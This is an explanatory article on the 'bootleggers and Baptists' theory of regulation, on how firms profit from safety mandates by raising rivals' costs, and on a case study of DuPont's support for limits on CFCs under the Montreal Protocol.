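# Firms that lobby for safety mandates favoring their own technology

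## What is the "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern?

A safety mandate legally requires products or firms to meet a safety standard, use a safety device or follow a safety procedure. Companies often resist such mandates because compliance costs money. But a company sometimes lobbies for a mandate that requires technology it owns, sells or can supply more cheaply than its rivals. Businesses in refrigerants, table saws and gasoline have been in this position, and AI companies that ask for safety rules are now suspected of seeking a similar advantage. Economists call the alliance that often forms behind such a rule "bootleggers and Baptists".

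The name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws too because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, used the pair in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) to explain why governments adopt rules that look needlessly expensive.

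### Yandle's argument

Yandle started from a puzzle he met at work. He had collected examples of wasteful regulation, such as a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability to review federal agencies' proposed rules. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew quite a bit. More puzzling, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and a few worried that the economists would get rid of them.

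Yandle came to think that regulators were minimising their own costs, rather than trying and failing to minimise society's, as he had once assumed. Their own costs were the risk of a mistake, the effort of enforcement, and trouble with legislators. A simple, uniform rule reduces the risk of mistakes and is easier to enforce, even when it is expensive for everybody else. Firms and unions want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully written rule can provide it while the public sees only the rule's public purpose.

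Politicians take part because they need resources to win elections, and organised groups can supply them. Yandle thought such deals worked best where the public already worried about a problem and the "solution" moved money from one group to another (in his example, from bartenders to bootleggers). The Baptists make the law respectable, the bootleggers have a reason to pay for the political effort, and the regulators get something easy to administer. The two groups don't need to meet, and Boudreaux and Meiners, who edited a volume on Yandle's work, describe the combination as often unintentional.

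Only a small part of the 1983 essay is about the bootleggers. Most of it concerns the conditions under which regulatory reform becomes possible. Yandle developed the theory further in a later paper. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. After the law passes, the Baptists also watch for violations, and so police a restriction that protects the bootleggers' trade.

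In the 1999 article, he also argues that the party with money at stake cares about a law's exact wording, so the wording is evidence of who stands to gain. Sunday laws, for example, restricted the sale of alcohol. A Baptist might also have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, but a bootlegger never would, because he needs drinkers.

Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required scrubbers (devices that remove sulfur from exhaust gas) at all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned low-sulfur coal. This removed much of a utility's reason to buy low-sulfur coal from the western states. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal celebrated, as did most environmental groups. Yandle listed other clues to the pattern: rules that specify a technology, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing facilities.

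He added that by the late 1990s some bootleggers had learned to make moral arguments like the Baptists'. When members of Congress attacked the tax subsidy for corn-based ethanol, the National Corn Growers Association marked Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's effect on global warming. A company's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of its motives, and the text of the rule is usually better evidence.

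### Capture is a different claim

Yandle was building on George Stigler's work. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Stigler argued that American oil refiners had sought import quotas, which cost consumers some $5 billion a year, instead of cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered refining. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. It may also seek subsidies, price controls, or measures that hold back substitutes for its product and encourage complements (goods used with it). Voters let this happen because each loses too little to make it worth learning about.

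Part of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks threatened railroads least there. Stigler's regression also leaves some room for the public interest, because limits for four-wheel trucks depended on the quality of a state's roads, as one would expect if legislators cared about road damage as well as railroads.

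George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" became the standard reference on regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry or firm steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

Later scholars have narrowed Stigler's claim. Sam Peltzman observes in his essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, that industries often fight new regulation, as they fought the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era and the social regulation of the 1970s, and gain influence over it afterwards. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, objects that Stigler treats "the industry" as one bloc when its firms often disagree about a rule. This objection matters for safety mandates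 because a mandate's sponsor often profits at the expense of its direct competitors.

Unlike capture, which concerns a rule's outcome, the bootleggers and Baptists pattern concerns who supported the rule. Some supporters can profit from a rule that is still good for the public. Another of Yandle's cases is the northern spotted owl, for which courts and agencies put more than five million acres of federal forest off limits to loggers in the early 1990s. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, reported first-quarter earnings of $86.6 million, up 81 percent from a year earlier. The owls kept their habitat regardless of who made money, and whether protecting them was worth the cost can't be judged from Weyerhaeuser's earnings.

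The earnings also don't prove regulatory capture, since Weyerhaeuser could have profited from the restrictions without helping to bring them about. Yandle does cite a report that the company paid biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own, which suggests it may have played a part.

### Design standards and performance standards

A design standard specifies the technology firms must use, while a performance standard specifies the result they must achieve and lets them choose the method. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, give the example of plants growing beside a railroad track. A performance standard might require the railroad to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or, more tightly, to keep them at least three feet from the track. A design standard could specify which herbicide to spray.

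The maker of that herbicide would prefer the design standard, because every railroad would have to buy its product and a cheaper method would be illegal however well it worked. Under the performance standard, the maker would have to compete with mowing, other herbicides, and anything invented later. This is why Yandle remarked that a firm with a patent on a technology is unlikely to support performance standards.

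By contrast, in its 2016 revision of Circular A-119, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies choosing a technical standard to consider whether it sets performance criteria instead of design criteria, where feasible, and whether small firms can comply with it.

The Mercatus Center, a research institute, notes that few regulations are purely one kind or the other. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead mention performance standards so narrow that they govern the output of a single pump, and others that regulators set at whatever level known technology can reach. If only one company's product reaches that level, the standard has the same effect as a rule that names the product.

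Performance standards also have drawbacks. Regulators need a reliable way to measure the result, and small firms may have to spend heavily to find out how to comply, so some would rather be told what to do. Coglianese (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, urges governments to study such drawbacks as carefully as the promised benefits.

A design standard can also hurt the firms that wanted it. Yandle warned in 1983 that a protected technology may become obsolete, and the rule that once protected its users would then require them to keep using outdated equipment.

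### Four kinds of sponsor

Companies that profit from safety mandates do so in different ways, and so they want different rules.

A patent owner collects royalties, or shuts rivals out altogether, when the law requires something it has patented. It therefore has the strongest reason to want a design standard, or a performance standard that only its technology can meet. Its gain depends on the licensing terms. Under OMB's circular, agencies must normally prefer "voluntary consensus standards". A standard that includes patented technology qualifies only if the body that wrote it has a policy of making the technology available to everyone without discrimination, either free or for a reasonable royalty. Even a reasonable royalty can add up to a lot of money when a whole industry must pay it.

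An equipment supplier sells the device that other companies must install. It may hold no patent, and the rule may cost it nothing, because its customers are the ones who must comply. In Stigler's terms, it sells a complement. His example was butter producers, who would like the state to encourage bread. A supplier can tolerate competitors if the mandate enlarges the market enough.

A low-cost complier has to obey the rule too, but it gains because the rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Lancieri and Zingales cite Hewlett-Packard's push for stricter environmental controls as an example. This kind of sponsor may be happy with a performance standard and, up to a point, prefer a stricter one. A company's support for flexible, technology-neutral rules therefore doesn't show that it has nothing to gain.

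A large firm can profit from a rule even without a technical lead if compliance has a high fixed cost. Suppose a rule requires every producer to run a compliance department that costs $10 million a year. That comes to $1 per unit for a company that sells ten million units, but $100 per unit for one that sells a hundred thousand. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from Peltzman: the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do good on balance. A large firm can also benefit from a rule it did not support. According to Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Wall Street firms opposed provisions of Dodd-Frank, yet large banks later took over community banks that could not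 bear the compliance costs as easily.

The same company can fit several of these descriptions at once, and it takes a calculation to tell whether it gains more from the rule than the rule costs it.

### Objections to the theory

Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once one knows the theory, which his critics consider a flaw. The economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2013) argued that people apply the idea almost entirely to contested policies, which probably have bootleggers and Baptists on both sides, so it works better as rhetoric than as analysis. Lee's account of the 2010 American health-care law supports this, since groups made moral arguments both for and against the law. If both sides of a bill have such a coalition, its presence cannot explain why the bill passed.

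The original example can also be read another way. A reader's comment at Econlib (2014) suggested that the cost of enforcement might explain why governments restricted the sale of alcohol but not drinking itself. A blog comment is a weak source, but the point is good, and Yandle himself had said that regulators like rules that are easy to enforce. The scrubber requirement is ambiguous in the same way, since an inspector can check for a scrubber more easily than for the sulfur in each delivery of coal. Suspicious details like these are a reason to investigate, but they can have innocent explanations.

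The theory also does little to explain why one coalition forms and not another. Yandle more or less conceded this when he called his idea a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman and credited Stigler with predicting which groups win. But Stigler's predictions have had a mixed record. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available but still found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. Coglianese adds that it does not easily explain the deregulation of trucking and airlines soon afterwards, when established firms lost rules that had supposedly protected them. Yandle's 1983 essay attributes this deregulation to changes in energy prices, technology and patterns of settlement, which made the old protections less valuable to the firms that held them.

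Defenders usually answer the complaint that the theory fits everything by citing more cases, which doesn't address it. For example, the Independent Institute's review of a 2014 book by Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith lists applications from the English Factory Act of 1833 to tobacco regulation.

*Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), a working paper by a former government economist, offers a better reply. It treats the pattern as universal and examines what varies, including which moral arguments succeed under different administrations and whether government institutions strengthen or restrain the coalitions. It also reports that companies which favour less regulation in general often resist the repeal of particular rules. The theory predicts this resistance, unlike the simpler view that businesses dislike regulation.

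Lee admires the theory but thinks Smith and Yandle go too far in holding that moral appeals fail in politics without hidden financial beneficiaries. His counterexample is laws against "price gouging" after a natural disaster. He doubts that local merchants want these laws, which might help them by discouraging outside sellers but also hold down their own prices. Politicians pass the laws anyway because voters detest price gougers and would punish a legislator who went easy on them.

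## When does a firm gain from a rule that raises its own costs?

A company that can comply with a safety mandate more cheaply than its rivals may profit from it, because their higher costs push up the price it can charge. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) presented the first formal model of when it works.

### How a rival's costs become profit

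Salop and Scheffman, who were interested in antitrust law, compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a rival goes out of business and then raises its prices. The predator loses money first and may never get it back. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because rivals with higher costs produce less even if they survive. They noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing.

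The strategy can also be profitable when it raises the company's own costs. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised labour costs for both large and small coal producers. The contract hurt the small producers more because they relied more on labour, while the large ones relied more on machinery.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The dominant firm sets the price and serves the customers the fringe leaves over. If a rule raises everybody's costs, the fringe supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if this price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. (It may gain even if the test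 fails, by changing its output.)

The size of the price increase depends on how buyers and rivals respond. For small changes, it works out as

price increase = R ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × f))

where R is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), d is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent), s is the rivals' share of the market, and f is the elasticity of their supply. Suppose the rivals have half the market, d is 0.5 and f is 2. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $2.

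Rivals usually lose and consumers usually pay more, but neither is certain. In Salop and Scheffman's *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), the price, rivals' profits and total welfare can each rise or fall. A rule that raises every firm's costs can even raise the whole industry's profits if new firms can't enter and buyers have no substitute.

The theory that firms can profit by raising their rivals' costs is easy to apply and hard to refute, as Scheffman later pointed out. *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Scheffman and Higgins, recalls his work on a Federal Trade Commission case alleging that the big oil companies bid up the price of crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. Scheffman found a theory under which this could be profitable, but the independents turned out to be growing, partly because the big companies were selling them more gasoline. The theory can show that a company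 had a motive, but investigators still have to check the facts.

### Two firms and a safety device

For example, suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each firm spends 20 to make a unit. A safety device would prevent some harm to third parties, but buyers won't pay extra for it. It would add 5 to A's cost per unit and 20 to B's.

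Each firm chooses its best output given the other's. Solving the two choices together gives

output = (100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) ÷ 3

and each firm's profit is the square of its output. Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the product above what they pay, is half the square of total output. The table gives the results for several arrangements.

| Situation | A's cost per unit | B's cost per unit | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus |
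|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 20 | 20 | 46.7 | 711 | 711 | 1,422 |
| Mandate, each firm uses its own device | 25 | 40 | 55 | 900 | 225 | 1,013 |
| Mandate, B pays A a royalty of 15 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 1,125 | 225 | 1,013 |
| Mandate, A licenses its device free | 25 | 25 | 50 | 625 | 625 | 1,250 |
| No mandate, A alone fits the device | 25 | 20 | 48.3 | 544 | 803 | 1,335 |

Under the mandate, A's profit rises from 711 to 900 even though each unit costs it more to make, while B's profit falls to 225. Profits and consumer surplus together fall by 707 (from 2,844.4 to 2,137.5), so the rule is worth having only if it prevents at least that much harm. A's profit doesn't show whether it does, just as Weyerhaeuser's earnings don't show whether the rule it faced was worth having.

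A gains only if the device adds more than twice as much to B's cost as to A's. If the device adds x to A's cost and y to B's, A's output changes from 80 ÷ 3 to (80 − 2x + y) ÷ 3, which is an increase only if y is greater than 2x. In this example x is 5 and y is 20, so A gains. If the device added only 10 to B's cost, A would earn the same as before, and if it added less than 10, A would earn less.

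The factor of two comes from Salop and Scheffman's test, which holds A's output fixed while B's cost rises by y. B cuts its output by half of y, so the price rises by half of y, and A gains only if this exceeds x, the rise in its own cost. Against a fringe of many small firms whose costs don't depend on how much they produce, the price would rise by the full y, so A would gain as long as its own cost rose by less than theirs. A modest cost advantage may therefore be enough against many small competitors but not against one large one.

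### A level field or exclusivity

Now suppose A licenses its device to B for a royalty of 15 per unit. B pays 5 for the device and 15 to A, which is what its own device would have cost. Its output and the price don't change, but A collects 225 in royalties and earns 1,125 altogether. The license also saves resources, because B now uses a device that costs 5 instead of one that costs 20. The harm prevented now has to be worth only 482 to justify the rule. A sponsor's profit can therefore rise while the rule's cost to society falls.

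A can't charge a royalty above 15, because B would then go back to its own device. But any royalty above about 2.1 leaves A better off than it was without the mandate, so A can have reason to lobby even if the royalty is small relative to the product's price.

If the license is free, both firms have costs of 25 and earn 625, so A loses 86. With these numbers, a company that cares only about profit and doesn't yet use the device would never ask for a mandate while giving the technology away.

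The answer changes if A already fits the device, perhaps because its managers think it right or because they fear lawsuits. Buyers won't pay for the extra safety and B doesn't provide it, so A earns 544 and B earns 803. A mandate with a free license raises A's profit to 625. Because A was already paying for the device, it gains from any increase in B's cost. That increase no longer has to be more than twice A's. A careful company can therefore have a financial reason to want the law to bind its rivals, even if it lets them use its technology for free.

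A would gain even more from exclusivity. A mandate that left B to use its own device would take A from 544 to 900, and one with the royalty of 15 would take it to 1,125. We would expect A to support a mandate whether it wanted a level playing field or a captive market. The terms on which it offers the technology, and whether it used the device before asking for the law, are more informative about its motive.

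A could also get back to 711 by removing the device, and that is more than the 625 it earns under the mandate with a free license. So this explanation holds only if something besides profit in the product market, such as conscience or liability, keeps A from removing it.

### Fixed costs and entry

The device discussed so far adds to the cost of each unit. Other rules impose a fixed cost, such as the cost of a testing laboratory, and much of what AI companies spend on compliance may be fixed. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own fixed costs as much as its rivals', or even more, provided that a rival leaves the market or stays out of it.

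Without the device, the same two firms each earn 711. If a rule costs each of them 100 a year, both stay and earn 611, so A is worse off. If the rule costs 800, both would lose money by staying, so one leaves. The survivor earns the monopoly profit of 1,600 minus the 800 cost, which leaves 800, more than the 711 it earned before. Buyers are worse off because the price rises from 46.7 to 60. If the rule costs more than 889, the survivor is worse off too, because its monopoly profit after the cost is less than 711.

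B might leave at a fixed cost much lower than 711. If B expects A to produce the monopoly output of 40 whatever happens, B can earn at most 400 before the fixed cost, so a fixed cost of 400 or more would keep it out. Hviid and Olczak argue that B should expect this, since A probably wouldn't have raised everybody's costs unless it meant to stay and take the market. That's plausible when A acts alone, but less convincing for a law with many supporters, because B may think that the law would have passed without A or that A backed it for other reasons.

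The result holds in most standard models of competition, because losing one competitor usually matters more when there are few. The company that stays can even be the less efficient one, within limits. But the argument requires that firms can avoid the cost by leaving. An established rival that has already built its testing laboratory, and can't sell it, has no reason to leave, whereas a newcomer that hasn't built one may never enter. Such fixed costs therefore protect established firms from newcomers more reliably than from each other.

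Hviid and Olczak conclude that a company that defends red tape, apparently against its own interest, may be doing so because the red tape reduces the number of its competitors. They cite Sharon Oster's work on American makers of brand-name drugs, who lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that put generic producers at a disadvantage.

### Getting a stricter rule by inventing

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes how A could get its mandate without lobbying or a captured regulator. In the model, a regulator who wants only to maximise public welfare announces a standard that applies equally to all firms. The firms then decide how much to spend on research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and finally the firms compete for customers. Puller assumes that everyone knows every firm's costs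 and that consumers don't care about the improvement, which benefits third parties.

The important assumption is that the regulator can't commit to keeping the standard fixed. Cheaper compliance makes a stricter standard worthwhile, so when a firm innovates, the regulator tightens the standard. Puller calls this the ratchet effect, and it discourages research. But the stricter standard also applies to the firm's rivals, and if they find it harder to meet, the innovator gains. Which effect is larger depends on the industry.

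Puller compared a monopolist with two competing firms, using a set of assumed costs. A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so it does no research. The regulator then achieves 83 percent of the possible improvement in welfare if it cannot commit to a standard, and 98 percent if it can. With two competing firms, the regulator achieves 99 percent even without commitment. If one firm held back its research, the other could do more and raise its rival's costs, so neither holds back much.

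When the firms have unequal compliance costs, the outcome depends on the size of the gap. If the second firm's costs are only somewhat higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, and the low-cost firm has almost no reason to innovate. If they are much higher, the low-cost firm innovates heavily, and the regulator sets a standard so strict that the other firm leaves the market. If they are higher still, the regulator does not regulate at all, so a firm can fail to get the rule it wants because its cost advantage is too large.

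These results come from particular equations and numbers, and Puller doesn't claim they hold generally. His industry examples are suggestive. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency standards. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool's managers "believe government regulations can be used to their competitive advantage". Maytag wasn't impartial, but the Department of Energy did worry that setting the standard at the more efficient firm's level might raise antitrust concerns, much as the regulator in the model would.

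Real regulators also know less than those in Puller's model, and they often depend on companies for the facts. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models how a firm can obtain stricter standards on its own products by choosing what scientific information to provide.

### Paying for a stricter rule

*Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2018) adds lobbying, partly to explain why DuPont came to support limits on the refrigerants it sold. In its model, two identical firms each choose whether to pay for a clean technology or keep a polluting one. The government then sets a tax on emissions. It values both public welfare and political contributions, and each firm offers to contribute more the closer the tax is to the level it wants. Finally, the firms produce and sell at the market price.

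In the model, for some levels of investment cost, one firm adopts the clean technology and lobbies for a high tax, while the other keeps polluting and lobbies for a low one. The clean firm pays no tax and gains customers and a higher price. It gains more from a tax increase than the polluter loses, so it outbids the polluter, and the tax ends up higher than the damage from the pollution would justify. The firms start out identical, and one creates a technical lead because it expects to be able to get the high tax.

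The main result of *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* is that lobbying can make the clean investment worthwhile. Without lobbying, the tax would be too low to repay the investment, and both firms would go on polluting. When demand barely responds to price, a switch to clean technology prompted by lobbying always increases welfare, even after counting the cost of the investment and the excessive tax.

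The effect of lobbying depends on the weight the government gives to contributions relative to welfare. If total demand is fixed and this relative weight is 0.25, the tax is a third higher than the damage. Grey cites a US estimate of only about 0.02, which would make the tax about 2 percent too high. At that level, lobbying would change a firm's decision only if the firm was already close to investing.

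The result also depends on the clean firm gaining more than the polluter loses, which isn't true in the two-firm example above. There the mandate gives A an extra 189 and costs B 486, so B would pay more to stop it than A would pay to get it. Even with the royalty, A gains only 414. A would need help from people who care about the harm, which is one reason for bootleggers to seek Baptists as allies.

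Grey acknowledges that industries usually unite against environmental rules and suggests some reasons. Firms in the same trade association may agree not to lobby against one another. A future government may repeal the rule, which makes the investment risky. And the firms that would gain may be small or new, without the money or connections to lobby effectively.

### What removes the gain

Imitation is the most direct threat to a sponsor's profit. In the two-firm example, A's gain disappears once B can copy the device, or invent another, for 10 or less per unit. Similarly, in Puller's model, as the share of each firm's research that benefits its rival rises from zero to 80 percent, research falls to zero and the regulator relaxes the standard. Patents are therefore very important to this strategy, and a sponsor without them may have only a few years to profit.

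Substitutes limit how far the price can rise. If buyers can switch to other products or imports that the rule doesn't cover, B's higher costs won't raise the price much, and A still has to pay for the device. In Salop and Scheffman's model, perfectly elastic demand removes the benefit. A sponsor therefore has reason to want a rule that also covers foreign producers and competing products.

The rule itself may also reduce demand, for example if the device makes the product awkward to use. Suppose the mandate reduces what every buyer is willing to pay by 10, so that the price becomes 90 minus total output. A then earns 711, the same as without the mandate, and any larger reduction leaves it worse off.

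Finally, legislators may make the rule stricter than its sponsor intended. If compliance costs A 15 per unit and B 30, A gains nothing from the rule, even though its cost is half of B's. If A's cost rises to 20 while B's stays at 30, A earns 544, down from 711 before the rule. If A can't meet the final standard at all, the rule it lobbied for will force it out of the market.

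## Why did chemical makers support bans on chemicals they sold?

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), asked governments to limit CFC emissions. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. CFCs that escape into the air eventually damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century, in September 1987. Six months later DuPont called for production to end altogether.

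DuPont expected to sell many of the chemicals that would replace CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that this expectation, the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation together explain why the company backed the treaty. They call its alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which is roughly Yandle's idea. The order of events doesn't support very well the cruder claim that DuPont wanted the treaty so that it could sell its substitutes.

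### From opposition to support

DuPont sold CFCs under the brand name Freon. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

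DuPont said nobody had proved that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. It helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other customers followed, and in 1978 the US federal government banned non-essential aerosol uses. American producers were left with excess capacity and couldn't raise their prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Most European governments imposed no such ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market.

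Meanwhile, DuPont had been looking for substitutes for CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that it identified HFC-134a, a chlorine-free hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But DuPont considered the candidates too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and it stopped funding the search as new regulation became less likely. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences had lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further controls.

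In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Atmospheric scientists had expected a slow decline, and they disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

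In a public statement in September 1986, DuPont still denied that current emissions posed any immediate hazard. But it conceded that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, and it supported an international agreement to limit emissions. It also said that companies could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years, given the "necessary incentives".

The treaty took another year. Benedick (2005), who had led the American delegation, told the Senate that the negotiations were contentious and that a late dispute inside the US administration made them harder. Environmental groups and the EPA wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years but accepted the 50 percent cut as a compromise.

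In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise to stop production. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, answered on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel assembled by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company gave no date, though officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

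### What DuPont stood to gain

CFCs were a small and not very profitable business for DuPont. The Los Angeles Times put sales at $600 million a year, about 2 percent of the company's revenue. In the early 1980s, its after-tax profit on CFCs was about 3 percent of sales. CFCs had become a commodity, and large customers demanded discounts.

Substitutes were likely to be more profitable than CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. Each substitute required complicated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, so only a handful of companies could make them. Customers would tolerate the higher price because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they wouldn't switch voluntarily while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create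 the market for substitutes.

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that a 1987 EPA team estimated the new chemicals would cost only three to five times as much as CFCs to produce. The gap between this estimate and the expected selling price may reflect disagreement about costs rather than profit, because different people made the two forecasts.

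DuPont would earn the same revenue from the new chemicals as from the old if it sold a fifth as much at five times the price. Its executives seem to have reasoned this way. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of the Freon division on the prospect of "a billion-pound market", which was less than half of the 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs the world produced in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the treaty was signed.

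All this shows that DuPont saw an opportunity. It's much weaker evidence that the opportunity changed the company's mind.

### Did it seek the treaty to sell substitutes?

DuPont had very little to sell as a substitute for CFCs in 1986, which is a difficulty for the view that it supported a ban in order to profit from substitutes. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, says it is simply wrong to think a substitute was already in hand. In a reply in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he explains that any competent chemist in 1974 could have listed a couple of dozen plausible alternatives. Much work remained before a chemical on such a list could pass toxicity tests and be made in a factory at a reasonable cost. *Lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post about the same dispute, adds that the crucial technical advances came after the political decision to cut CFCs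 by 50 percent. According to Grist, the threat of regulation motivated that work.

DuPont's spending fits this account. Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont revived its research programme in 1986 and committed over $30 million to it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. He puts its spending in the late 1970s at about $70 million, though other figures are far lower. In Grey's model of lobbying, a firm adopts the clean technology and then lobbies for the rule that makes it profitable, whereas DuPont mostly lobbied first and adopted the technology afterwards.

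The 1980 patent is the best evidence against Parson's argument. DuPont had a head start, and European producers suspected at the time that it had changed its position because of a technical breakthrough. But a company with a breakthrough would presumably have wanted strict controls soon. DuPont's scientists instead recommended holding production at its existing level, and the company then argued for a slow transition. Even after the treaty was signed, its chairman opposed deeper cuts.

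A more cynical reading of the proposal to freeze production is that producers wanted higher prices. Capping a whole industry's output tends to raise the price, so producers can earn more from the same chemical without developing a new one. Maxwell and Briscoe acknowledge that outsiders might have seen the freeze this way, but they think the producers understood it as a first step toward substitutes, since customers would not stay loyal to a product that might run short. The producers may have had both motives. If DuPont was counting on scarcity to raise its profits, Congress reduced the gain in 1990 with a windfall profits tax on CFCs.

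Patent expiry can't explain why DuPont gave up on CFCs in 1986, because the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that the expiry had no influence. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's paper, quotes Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the industry backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and it could market more profitable compounds. His point about profit is plausible. Andersen and colleagues recount that some sceptics went further and claimed that the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell HFCs, which is hard to reconcile with the decade DuPont spent disputing the science.

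The threat of an American ban explains more of DuPont's support. If the treaty failed, DuPont expected an American law that would bind it but leave ICI and Atochem free to sell, as had happened with aerosols. A treaty would bind all three. In its 1986 statement, DuPont insisted that only cooperation among countries would work and asked that any further American rules be consistent with international agreements. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. DuPont was much like the firm in the earlier two-firm example that already bears the cost of a safety device and gains when the law binds its rival too, except that DuPont only expected to bear the cost.

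Fear of lawsuits may also have played a part, since CFCs would have been awkward to defend in court after DuPont's own scientists had predicted serious ozone loss. But Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, don't mention liability among the reasons, and DuPont kept selling CFCs for years after 1988. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably have stopped sooner.

The 1988 decision needs a separate explanation, because the business case was the same on 4 March as on 24 March. The obvious change in between was the NASA panel's report. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe give this little weight because, in their view, management had already committed itself to substitutes in 1986. Falkner points out that the panel did not prescribe a policy, so DuPont could have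 gone on defending the 50 percent cut, as most of its customers did. Both points are fair, but they do not explain why DuPont made the decision when it did.

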